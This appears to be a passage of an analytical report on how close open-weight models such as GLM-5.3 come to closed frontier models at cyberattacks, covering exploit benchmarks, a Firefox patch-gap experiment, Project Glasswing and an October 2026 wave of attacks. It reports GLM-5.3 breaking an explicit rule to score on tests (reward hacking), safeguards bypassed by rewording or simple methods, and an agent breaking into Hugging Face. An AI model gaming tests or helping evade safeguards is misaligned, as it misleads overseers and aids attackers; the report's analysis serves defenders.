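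Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%), compared with 56 (13.7%) for Mythos Preview. If the two models were equally good and every attempt were independent, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about half the time. Attempts at the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together, which makes the comparison even less precise. The test therefore shows that the two models are close, but not which is better.

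At a success rate of 12%, about one attempt in eight would work, and an attacker who fails in private loses only money and time. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu* (2026), a machine-written summary of a report in The Decoder, says that the smaller Flash model built a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for 20.40 dollars at Z.ai's prices. If that covers only the successful attempt, and if Flash fails as often as the full model, each working exploit would cost about 167 dollars, which is still very cheap.

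Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on all three cyber tests, though its lead on ExploitGym shrank from 25 tasks after two hours to ten after six hours. Mythos 5 was far ahead of both at exploitation. Anthropic found GLM-5.3 to be just below Mythos Preview, which is also the level Epoch's index implies.

Fasano and colleagues also found that simple methods bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but the same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

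Anthropic sells access to closed models, and customers can often run open-weight ones for less, so it would gain if governments or companies became warier of downloading a rival Chinese model. newsroomamerica.com's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) places the study in a wider dispute in which Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, wants more open US models and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favours caution. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since everyone who runs a large open-weight model needs chips.

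This interest is a better reason to doubt Anthropic's emphasis than to doubt its measurements. Reporting that a free model nearly equals Anthropic's own restricted product doesn't obviously help sell that product, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's skills can help defenders as well. Outsiders can test GLM-5.3, and CAISI had already published similar conclusions. 日本時事新聞 reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute released a detailed technical report on its own test. Few outsiders can repeat Mythos Preview's 56 successes, however, because Anthropic controls who may use that model.

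### Irregular's simulated networks

Building an exploit is only one part of an attack. In October, the security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out whole operations, using the 13 private scenarios of CyScenarioBench. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 never refused and finished three scenarios in at least one run.

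In these three, GLM-5.3 started from a single compromised application, moved to other machines in the simulated network and retrieved the target data. It coordinated several machines at once and repaired its own tools when they failed. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that Irregular had never recorded a better result for an open-weight model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

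GLM-5.3's three out of 13 scenarios is 23%, but that is not comparable with the CyScenarioBench scores of closed models, which are the share of all runs that succeed. On that measure, GLM-5.3 would score 23% if it completed the three scenarios in every run, but only 2% if it had ten runs per scenario and succeeded once in each of the three. Its score would therefore be at most 23%, below the 29.2% of Mythos Preview, if Irregular used the same scenarios for both.

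This difference is larger than the one Anthropic found. Mythos Preview seems to have been better than GLM-5.3 at long operations, even though the two were almost equally good at building exploits. GLM-5.2 had shown a similar weakness on AISI's range.

Irregular's result is hard to convert into a lag in months. Pogorelec writes that GLM-5.3 followed a progression that Irregular had seen in closed models, starting with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If GLM-5.3 only matched GPT-5.2, it was more than eight months behind when its weights came out, but the lag was shorter if it matched a later model.

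Irregular's business is testing AI systems, so it benefits if companies follow its advice to test models carefully before giving them more autonomy. Irregular used the officially released version of GLM-5.3, which other testers can also obtain, but they can't repeat the 13 private scenarios.

### Right answers from memory

Irregular also looked at how GLM-5.3 finds flaws. Its researchers added vulnerabilities to open-source programs and asked the model to identify them. They then used an AI agent to help review records of successful runs. In roughly 80% of these runs, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer.

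Popular open-source code appears many times in training data, so a model may have memorized the original version of a file that the researchers changed. It could then find the planted flaw by comparing the two versions. Removing internet access doesn't prevent this. Irregular had seen closed models do it too.

No instruction in the first test forbade GLM-5.3 from writing out code from memory, so it is misleading to call those runs cheating. In a separate test, Irregular explicitly prohibited this, but the model repeatedly reproduced code word for word and used it to reach correct answers. Irregular considers this a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns a good mark by evading a rule that the task depends on. If developers reward such answers during training, they may teach a model to break instructions more often.

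The effect on a score is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let *p* be the share of flaws a model can find by analysing unfamiliar code, and let *m* be the share of programs it remembers. If memory always reveals the planted flaw, then

score = *m* + (1 − *m*)*p*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can find 40% of flaws by analysis and remembers half of the programs. It would score 100% on the programs it remembers and 40% on the others, or 70% overall. On private code it has never seen, it would score 40%. A tester who looked only at the answers couldn't tell this model from one that could find 70% of the flaws by analysis.

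In this example, memory contributes to 50 of every 70 successes, or 71%. But the model would have found 20 of those 50 flaws without it. Irregular's 80% therefore doesn't mean that GLM-5.3 would have failed without memory in four out of five successful runs. In some of those runs, memory gave the model an early clue, while in others it only supported something the model had already found. The score without memory could be slightly lower or much lower, and only a test on unfamiliar code would show which.

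This kind of memory is much less useful for finding new flaws in real software. A flaw that nobody has noticed is usually in every version the model saw in training, so the model has no clean copy to compare it with. A test with flaws planted in well-known code therefore tends to overstate how good a model is at finding new flaws.

CyberGym has a related problem. The software flaws it uses are old, and their fixes are public. Z.ai's precautions stopped GLM-5.3 from looking up the fixes, but not from using any it had memorized. Memorization should help less than in Irregular's test, because CyberGym already gives the model a description of the flaw, and the model still has to build an input that triggers it. On ExploitBench and ExploitGym, knowing where the flaw is helps even less, though a model might have memorized a published attack.

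The effect on the lag depends on whether GLM-5.3 relies on memory more than closed models do. If all the models gain about equally from memory, the test is easier for all of them, and Epoch's method will give it a lower difficulty. If memory instead added five percentage points to GLM-5.3's CyberGym score and nothing to the others, the capability estimated from CyberGym alone would be three index points too high, assuming the same slope and cap as before.

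If the whole index score were off by that much, GLM-5.3's true score would be 157 instead of 160, and its lag in mid-October would be at least 7.4 months instead of 6.3. The actual error would be smaller, because CyberGym is only one of the tests in the index.

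## What has been seen in real software

A model can do well on tests of old or well-known code by relying on memory, so it helps to use flaws that became public only after its training. In autumn 2026, Epoch researchers did this by having GLM-5.3 attack Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). They used the six versions that Mozilla, its developer, released between 17 September and 26 October. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, so the model is very unlikely to have memorized the relevant fixes.

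### Attacking Firefox through its own fixes

The experiment relies on the patch gap, the time between a security fix becoming public and reaching users. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a fix once Mozilla adds it to the public code, even if the update comes out days later. The fix reveals that the version people are still using has a flaw.

GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours to build an attack on a Firefox version, using only information that was public when that version came out. It succeeded against all six versions. It produced a web page that read a file from the computer of any Firefox user who opened it and sent the file to the attacker, without a click or a download. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in compute, and the fastest took 12 hours.

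Ament and colleagues spent over 100,000 dollars in total on their Firefox research, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. That is about 17 times the combined cost of the six successful attacks. The 1,000-dollar figure therefore applies to someone who already has a working setup. A newcomer would have to pay for some of the preparation too, but could then reuse it on each new release.

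Six successes out of six is a strong result, but the six aren't independent. The attacks on the most recent versions all relied on a second flaw that nobody had published. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder, so the success rate could be lower on later versions.

GLM-5.3 failed against Google Chrome, although Epoch also spent about $100,000 on that attempt. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. The failure does show that a good benchmark result doesn't carry over to every real target. In Anthropic's tests, the smaller Flash model reportedly built a cheap Chrome attack. That doesn't conflict with GLM-5.3's failure if the attack used a known flaw in an old version, because exploiting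 such a flaw is much easier than breaking into the current version.

Anthropic had run a similar experiment with Mythos Preview, and its *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, which concerns flaws that already have a public fix, reports eight working attacks from 18 recent Firefox patches. Comparing this with GLM-5.3's six out of six doesn't show which model is better, because Anthropic counted patches and Epoch counted versions, and an attacker needs only one usable patch per version. If each patch gave an independent 44% chance of success, three patches would produce at least one working attack 83% of the time, and five would do so 95% of the time. Anthropic also required the attack to run code, while Epoch required it to steal a file.

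Mozilla can use the experiment to judge how quickly an update must reach users, which it can't do from GLM-5.3's index score of 160, a comparison with other models. GLM-5.3 finished the task in two days at most, while Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. Epoch described the task as a security exercise, and the safeguards on hosted copies of the model, including Z.ai's, blocked none of the work.

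A real attack also involves finding targets, delivering the attack and avoiding detection, according to Anthropic, and all of these take time and money. Lambert (2026) notes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the hacker in the Firefox attack would also have to get people to visit the page. Nobody was defending Epoch's offline environment, and skilled researchers had built it, though they meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker.

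### More flaws, or more searching

Every published fix opens a new patch gap, and the number of fixes rose steeply in 2026. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 notable organizations disclosed in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. The total exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. In June it reached around 1,500, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos Preview, according to a count by Epoch's Luke Emberson that Mantell and Stewart reported.

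Microsoft's monthly updates show a similar increase. In *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026*, Ullrich (2026) counted 622 flaws, 62 of them critical, plus 427 in Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome and Microsoft's Edge browser. In *Microsoft Patch Tuesday October 2025*, Ullrich (2025) counted 157 flaws, eight of them critical. The 2025 count leaves out flaws in cloud services and third-party software, so the true increase may be less than fourfold.

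More searching could produce this rise even without better models. Suppose a company finds 100 flaws by spending a million dollars. To find 362, an increase of 262%, it could keep the same budget and use a model that finds 3.62 times as many flaws per dollar. It could also spend 3.62 million dollars on the old model, provided that the extra money was as productive as the first million.

Spending on the search did rise sharply. Project Glasswing offered up to 100 million dollars in credits for Anthropic's models, and OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. There is also some evidence that earlier models could have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI cites the startup AISLE, which said that even some small open models recognized several of the flaws Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. (Recognizing a flaw in a given piece of code is presumably easier than finding it in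 a whole program.)

The best evidence against crediting the whole increase in discovered flaws to greater skill comes from curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library. Its maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Part of the increase elsewhere may therefore come from code that nobody had yet searched with a good model. If so, the number of flaws found should fall once companies have worked through the backlog.

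These figures are weak evidence of how far open-weight models lag. Epoch chose organizations that had access to Mythos Preview, a closed model, and those organizations were searching their own software. A disclosed flaw also doesn't mean that anyone has exploited it. When Microsoft released its July update, attackers had exploited two of the 622 flaws it fixed. But attackers could then study the other 620 fixes, and Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build attacks from Windows patches even without the source code. Epoch has not tested whether open-weight models can do this.

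### "Black October"

In October 2026 security experts began to speak of "Black October", after a run of critical disclosures and break-ins. The most important disclosure was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws that had been in the programming language PHP for about ten years. By one estimate, 70% of websites use PHP. *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026) reports that researchers found the flaws with the help of AI models. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that both flaws scored 9.2 on a ten-point severity scale and that a leak led to emergency fixes.

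On 21 October, the day the fixes came out, some European governments took websites offline. The same day, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had not yet seen anyone exploit the flaws. But *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, and mass activity began shortly after the fixes appeared. On 26 October CISA confirmed that attackers were using the flaws and gave civilian federal agencies three days to repair their systems.

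Other cases followed within days. *Max-Severity GitLab Vulnerability Exploited Against Alpine Linux* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers used a maximum-severity flaw in GitLab, a software development platform, against the Alpine Linux project. On 29 October, hackers stole about six billion dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

Reuters surveyed 16 companies to find out how widespread the surge was. Most reported sharp increases, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026), which carried the report. These seven compared October 2026 with October 2025:

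| Company | Change in incidents or attacks |
|---|---|
| Sygnia | Tripled |
| Kroll | Up 72% |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% |
| Rapid7 | Up 41%, but no rise in severe incidents |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Up 27% |
| Sophos | Flat, but billable hours up 23% |
| Huntress | Flat |

The increase is probably real, since companies in several countries saw it and some were turning victims away. Its size is uncertain, because a company that gains customers will see more incidents even if each customer has no more than before, and because all these companies benefit from demand for their services.

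It is harder to say how much of this AI caused. A consultant at GuidePoint Security told Axios that he was already swamped before the October disclosures, because ransomware gangs had returned from a summer lull. Sabin (2026) reports in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* that another team spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed exploits, many of which did not work. Such work exhausts defenders even when no attack succeeds. Lake adds that some of the month's incidents were plain human error.

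Investigators linked the Binance theft to North Korea. The analysis company Chainalysis thought the thieves had probably used automation to move the money and cover their tracks, which is different from using an AI model to break in. In the days after the theft, hackers spoiled food in dozens of European supermarkets by tampering with refrigeration systems. *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (Sabin, 2026) reports that there was no clear evidence that AI or automation played a part.

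### Attacks linked to open-weight models

Investigators have linked several attacks from this period to open-weight models. In one, a hacker's AI agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites over a few weeks and succeeded at about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, puts the cost at about $5,000 in tokens, or $50 per breach.

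The security company CrowdStrike found a second case, carried out by a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes a third case, investigated by the Israeli company Dream, in which attackers used the PHP flaws against firewalls, the devices that filter a network's traffic.

| Attack | Outcome | AI tools that investigators found | Source |
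|---|---|---|---|
| Company websites, from 25 September | More than 1,200 targeted, about 100 companies breached | DeepSeek and Claude Code | Forlini |
| Vapor Panda, 11 days in October | More than 200 organizations in 14 countries targeted | DeepSeek and a commercial model | Sabin |
| Firewalls, 25 October | Full control of 25 servers, three of them in a US government-affiliated network | Claude Code; a hacking tool set up for DeepSeek and Kimi | The Hacker News |

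DeepSeek and Moonshot publish the weights of their main models, so open-weight models very probably contributed to at least the first two attacks. How much they contributed is less clear, because the attackers combined them with other tools. Claude Code is a harness that can run other companies' models, and Z.ai used it to test GLM-5.3, so its presence doesn't prove that a Claude model took part.

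An attacker's settings may also list models that the attacker never used in an attack. Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, examined an attacker who had set up models from at least six developers. The attacker relied mainly on DeepSeek and used Claude Code only to test connections.

This case also shows that an attacker may use an open-weight model without downloading it. The attacker used DeepSeek's model through the company's own hosted service, so the company could have refused the requests or closed the account. OpenAI did both when the same attacker apparently tried its models. The attacker was helped by the hosted service's weak safeguards, which a closed model could also have had. The website attacker also paid for tokens, and so probably used models hosted by a company.

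All of DeepSeek's independent attempts in Unit 42's case failed. The attacker took data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 other systems by hand. The evidence of autonomous work is from May, though, and the website campaign four months later succeeded about 100 times.

None of these reports links an attack to GLM-5.3, the model Epoch's estimate is based on. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse in AISI's tests than GLM-5.2, which is weaker than GLM-5.3. If the attackers used V4-Pro or an older model, they succeeded with models well behind the frontier. For mass attacks on poorly protected websites, a low price and the ability to keep trying may matter more than the last few months of progress.

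Free attack frameworks such as Artex and Cairn, which direct AI agents through much of a break-in, have spread at the same time. On 13 November the FBI warned that hackers had used Artex worldwide, in some cases going from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours (Sabin, 2026, *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*). Sam Rubin of Unit 42 told Axios that open-weight models were close to the frontier and, combined with such tools, were "really hitting organizations hard".

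Rubin sees many attacks, but his company also sells protection against them. Artex also works with closed models, as Vapor Panda's use of a commercial one probably shows, so an attacker's use of the framework doesn't by itself show which kind of model they chose. Amazon found that hackers had used Artex to steal access to other people's AI models and then used that access to run further attacks.

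### An open-weight model on the defending side

The best-documented defensive use of an open-weight model came in July 2026, after an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face. The attacker reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company wanted AI agents to work out what the attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

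Hugging Face first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the analysis required sending large amounts of real attack code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Agents using the model reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials that the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours rather than the days the company would normally have expected, and the stolen credentials and attack data never left its systems.

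GLM-5.2 was about four months behind the best closed models on most cyber tests, but Hugging Face needed a model that was good enough and would do the work. The company hosts open-weight models, so it has a commercial interest in them, and nobody has published a comparison with how a closed model would have done if it had not been blocked. Still, Hugging Face had an actual intrusion to investigate, and it said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

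### Why the attacker's model often stays unknown

Hugging Face had the full log of the attack but could not tell which model was behind it. It considered both a closed model with broken safeguards and an unrestricted open-weight model. Scientific American reports that the attacker was one of OpenAI's own agents, running GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. The public learned this because OpenAI investigated and disclosed it.

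If the agent had run on downloaded weights, no developer would have had records to check, and attackers rarely report which tools they use. Attacks that use hosted models are therefore more likely to show up in public evidence. In Unit 42's case, the researchers could see the attacker's files only because the agent had accidentally put them on the open internet.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, listed 289 attacks between 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which someone had reported or credibly suspected the use of AI. Published reports did not name the model in 170 of them. The number of entries rose from 80 in 2025 to 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026, but the count partly depends on how many companies look for AI use and write about it.

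Cases in which investigators identify the model can understate how often attackers use private copies of open-weight models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers carry out 100 attacks, half with hosted models and half with private copies of open-weight ones. If investigators identify the model in 60% of the first group and 10% of the second, they will have 30 identified cases involving hosted models and five involving private copies. Private copies would then make up 14% of the identified cases, although attackers used them half the time.

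The lack of a public link between GLM-5.3 and any attack is only weak evidence that attackers have not used it. A very large wave of attacks with the model would probably have left some trace by now, as attacks with DeepSeek have. Smaller campaigns could easily have gone unnoticed, or companies may still be investigating them. On 12 November, for example, Palo Alto Networks published its findings on 25 operations that attackers had carried out with Cairn in August and September. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, so reports on any early attacks with it may not have been published yet.

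## Whether the lag gives defenders enough time

AISI calls the lag preparation time, because defenders with access to the strongest closed models can act before anyone can download a model with similar skills but without the same safeguards. Anthropic based Project Glasswing on this idea. In its launch announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company predicts that skills like those of Mythos Preview will soon spread, possibly to developers who won't release them safely. It therefore gave early access to the model to Apple, Google, Microsoft and other large companies, along with more than 40 organisations that maintain important software.

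If GLM-5.3 counts as the first open-weight model near that level, these partners had a head start of 143 days, from 7 April to 28 August. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations on 2 June, 87 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools eventually. But the partners matter more than their number suggests, because so many others run their software.

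The head start also helps defenders less if attackers can use closed models themselves. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models he was authorised to test the systems. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got past the objection by rewording his request.

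Safeguards have become stricter since then. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 blocked all 50 attack tasks for ordinary users. Vetted users in the tier for authorised attack testing could run all of them, and the model completed 34. But in the tier for purely defensive work, the safeguards blocked 46 of the 50. A company that wants to check its own network by attacking it therefore has to apply for the attack-testing tier before it can start.

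### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Defenders have been very successful at finding flaws. Anthropic's 22 May progress update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. In October, Anthropic put the total at no fewer than 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July, according to The Hacker News. That figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic estimates that the true impact is at least five times higher.

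Outsiders can't see how many of these flaws the partners have fixed, because companies often repair their own products without saying who found the problem. They can follow only the open-source part of the project, in which Anthropic scans public code and reports flaws to the people who maintain it. Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals on a dashboard:

| Open-source findings up to 2 November 2026 | Number |
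|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed in the project's code | 629 |

Outside firms had checked only 17% of the findings, and maintainers had fixed 12% of the flaws reported to them. More than two months after GLM-5.3's weights came out, nearly 4,500 reported flaws still had no known fix. Some reports went to maintainers without an outside check, so not all of the reported flaws had been confirmed.

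The security company VulnCheck sees this as a failure. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), it counts only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The 629 figure is the better measure of how much safer the software has become.

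By that measure, maintainers are still fixing flaws. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the dashboard showed 421 fixes in early September, so maintainers added 208 in about eight weeks. At that pace, they would need more than three years to fix the other reported flaws, even if Anthropic stopped looking for new ones. Some of those flaws will turn out not to need a fix, which would shorten that time.

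VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Garrity concludes that the flaws are less dangerous than Anthropic suggested. That may be right, but we would also expect a low number if developers fixed the flaws before attackers found them. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has a commercial interest in the question.

Better evidence for the critics comes from the maintainers. Of the flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, examined 34 of 45 reports from Anthropic. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. Every false or exaggerated report takes time that a maintainer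 could have spent on a serious flaw. Anthropic reported in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

Checking findings carefully helps, but it limits how many can be reported. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search that checks each finding and attaches proof before reporting it. By his own count, maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings, but 15 projects are much easier to look after than 680.

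Waiting is also risky. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in the ledger in September and 1,670 in November, and it attributes the rise to other people finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. If so, attackers with a good model could find them too.

### From a fix to an updated computer

In May, Anthropic put the average time to fix a serious flaw at two weeks. This probably understates how long maintainers take, because the average leaves out flaws that haven't been fixed yet. At that point, maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. Even after maintainers fix a flaw, users aren't protected until they install the fix.

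Installation often takes longer. Moody's found that organisations typically need three months to patch flaws that attackers are exploiting, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine. If that is the time from a fix to its installation, we can compare the whole process with the 143-day head start:

- If the developer takes two weeks and users take three months, a flaw had to reach the developer by 15 May for a typical user to be protected when GLM-5.3's weights came out.
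- If the developer takes 90 days, the usual limit before a finder publishes the details, even a flaw reported on 7 April would have stayed open on a typical user's computer until early October.

So the head start was long enough for flaws that were found early and fixed fast, with the fixes installed at normal speed, but it was too short for most of the open-source flaws. Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. Anthropic reports that business customers used a public model, Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

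Some systems will never be patched, whether open-weight models are six months behind or two years. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices, that would let an attacker set up a convincing fake website for a bank. The library's developers have fixed the flaw, but a device is safe only after its manufacturer has built the fix into an update and the owner has installed it. Manufacturers also stop supporting old devices. If one device in a hundred never gets the update, tens of millions stay vulnerable. For these devices, other protections matter more, such as keeping them off the public internet.

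The published fixes also increase the risk for people who update slowly, since GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's fixes into attacks within two days. Zorz (2026) reports in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* that Project Zero, Google's security research team, will nevertheless shorten its disclosure deadline to 30 days in 2028. That pressures developers to write fixes sooner, but it doesn't protect users who don't install them.

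### Would an open-weight Mythos have been a disaster?

In early October, Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected more incidents, but "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". He noted that GLM-5.3 had reached about the same level, and that its weights had been public for more than a month with little visible effect.

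However, we can't infer much from an August release about what an April release would have done, because by August Glasswing's partners had been fixing flaws for almost five months. If the model had been released in April, attackers would have had it while Firefox still contained many of the 271 flaws that Mozilla later fixed. But maintainers had fixed only one in eight of the reported open-source flaws even by November, so Lambert could fairly reply that much of the software was hardly safer in August than in April. How much the delay helped depends largely on the partners' own products, and there is no public count of fixes for those.

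On 30 October, after the surge of disclosures and break-ins that month, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He conceded that he should have defined "fine", and that people in AI safety who had soberly predicted an unstable period deserved more credit. He now expects the software industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works, which he thinks people will manage.

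Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned in a post on 17 August that open-weight models with cyber skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The post linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and weeks earlier its own test agents had broken into Hugging Face. But Brockman and Lambert both expected attacks to speed up, and they differ over how alarming that is. So far the evidence fits an acceleration better than a disaster, although nobody has publicly tied GLM-5.3 to an attack.

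Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders. His company used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in, and he says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He says a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, while a hospital can't. He also says companies should not publish the weights of models with dangerous capabilities.

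Delangue and Papadatos can each be right about part of the problem. Once someone has built a good defensive system, copying it costs almost nothing, which supports Delangue's argument. But each hospital must still test it, connect it to old equipment and train its staff, and Papadatos is right that attackers face fewer such delays. Delangue's argument is strongest for organisations like Hugging Face, which had skilled staff and servers ready when it needed them. Both men also have a stake in the dispute, since Hugging Face hosts open-weight models and SaferAI campaigns for safeguards.

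Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, gives more reasons to expect defenders to gain. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he writes that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their own software before releasing it. He adds that skilled attackers have less to gain from AI because they can already break into almost any organisation without it. But he considers open weights a real danger. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he points out that a hacker who uses a closed model leaves a record with its developer, while one who runs GLM-5.2 on private machines does not. He wants defenders to get the best closed models quickly, even if some attackers get them too.

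### Whether restricting models can work

Uren calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He thinks governments should instead improve the security of their own and companies' systems, to prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. In AISI's tests, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro already did about as well as Mythos 5 less than five months after Mythos 5 was released, though the leading open-weight models still need far more than a desktop to run.

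His argument is convincing against restricting these skills forever, but weaker against delaying them. If developers can hold back a capability for five months and companies fix thousands of flaws in that time, the delay is useful even though it is temporary.

Another commentary in Lawfare argues that a shorter delay, keeping Mythos or GPT-5.5 within a trusted circle for 90 days, would probably achieve less than hoped, and that the government should first find out whether companies are fixing the flaws that new models reveal. The timeline above supports part of this. Ninety days is enough for a developer who acts quickly to write and ship a fix, but not for most users to install it if that takes them another three months. Restricting access and fixing flaws also compete for money and attention. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* says that Washington and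 the industry spend heavily on restricting access while underfunding long-term protection.

### What governments and developers have done

No public US rule requires testing open-weight models before release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That summer, The Next Web wrote that the framework covered cyber-risk reviews of certain closed models but reportedly did not cover open-source ones. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that officials would not disclose how the framework works. As of early December, it was unclear from public information whether it had been extended to open-weight models.

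Even a broader framework would have little effect on a Chinese developer that chose not to take part. Some cooperation is possible without such a framework, since the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights.

Restrictions on closed models can also use up the head start, because open-weight developers keep working while those models are unavailable. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned 19 days later, on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). Saxe objected at the time that the withdrawal kept Mythos from defenders just as attackers gained GLM-5.2.

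Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, until 28 August, and gave selected security partners the model first, which was a small version of the Glasswing idea. Two weeks would have been about enough for a fast developer to fix a known flaw, but hardly enough for users to install the fix. Chinese rules may not encourage longer delays. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, says they focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic cyber misuse.

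AISI doesn't think any current approach can guarantee that an open-weight model is safe. It says that training, safeguards, auditing and access measures could reduce the risk, especially when combined.

| Area | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Moonshot left hacking data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training | The model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges |
| Safeguards | Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to refuse some requests | Simple methods got past this in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's tests |
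| Auditing | Government institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights came out | A test finds a danger but does not remove it |
| Access | Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to security partners first | The restriction ended with the release of the weights |

Delayed access is the most useful of the four for preparation because it gives defenders time with the model itself. Companies can also add safeguards outside the model. Mistral, for example, has released a small model that screens text and images for forbidden content, but an attacker with a private copy of a model will not install that filter.

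### What could lengthen or shorten the lag

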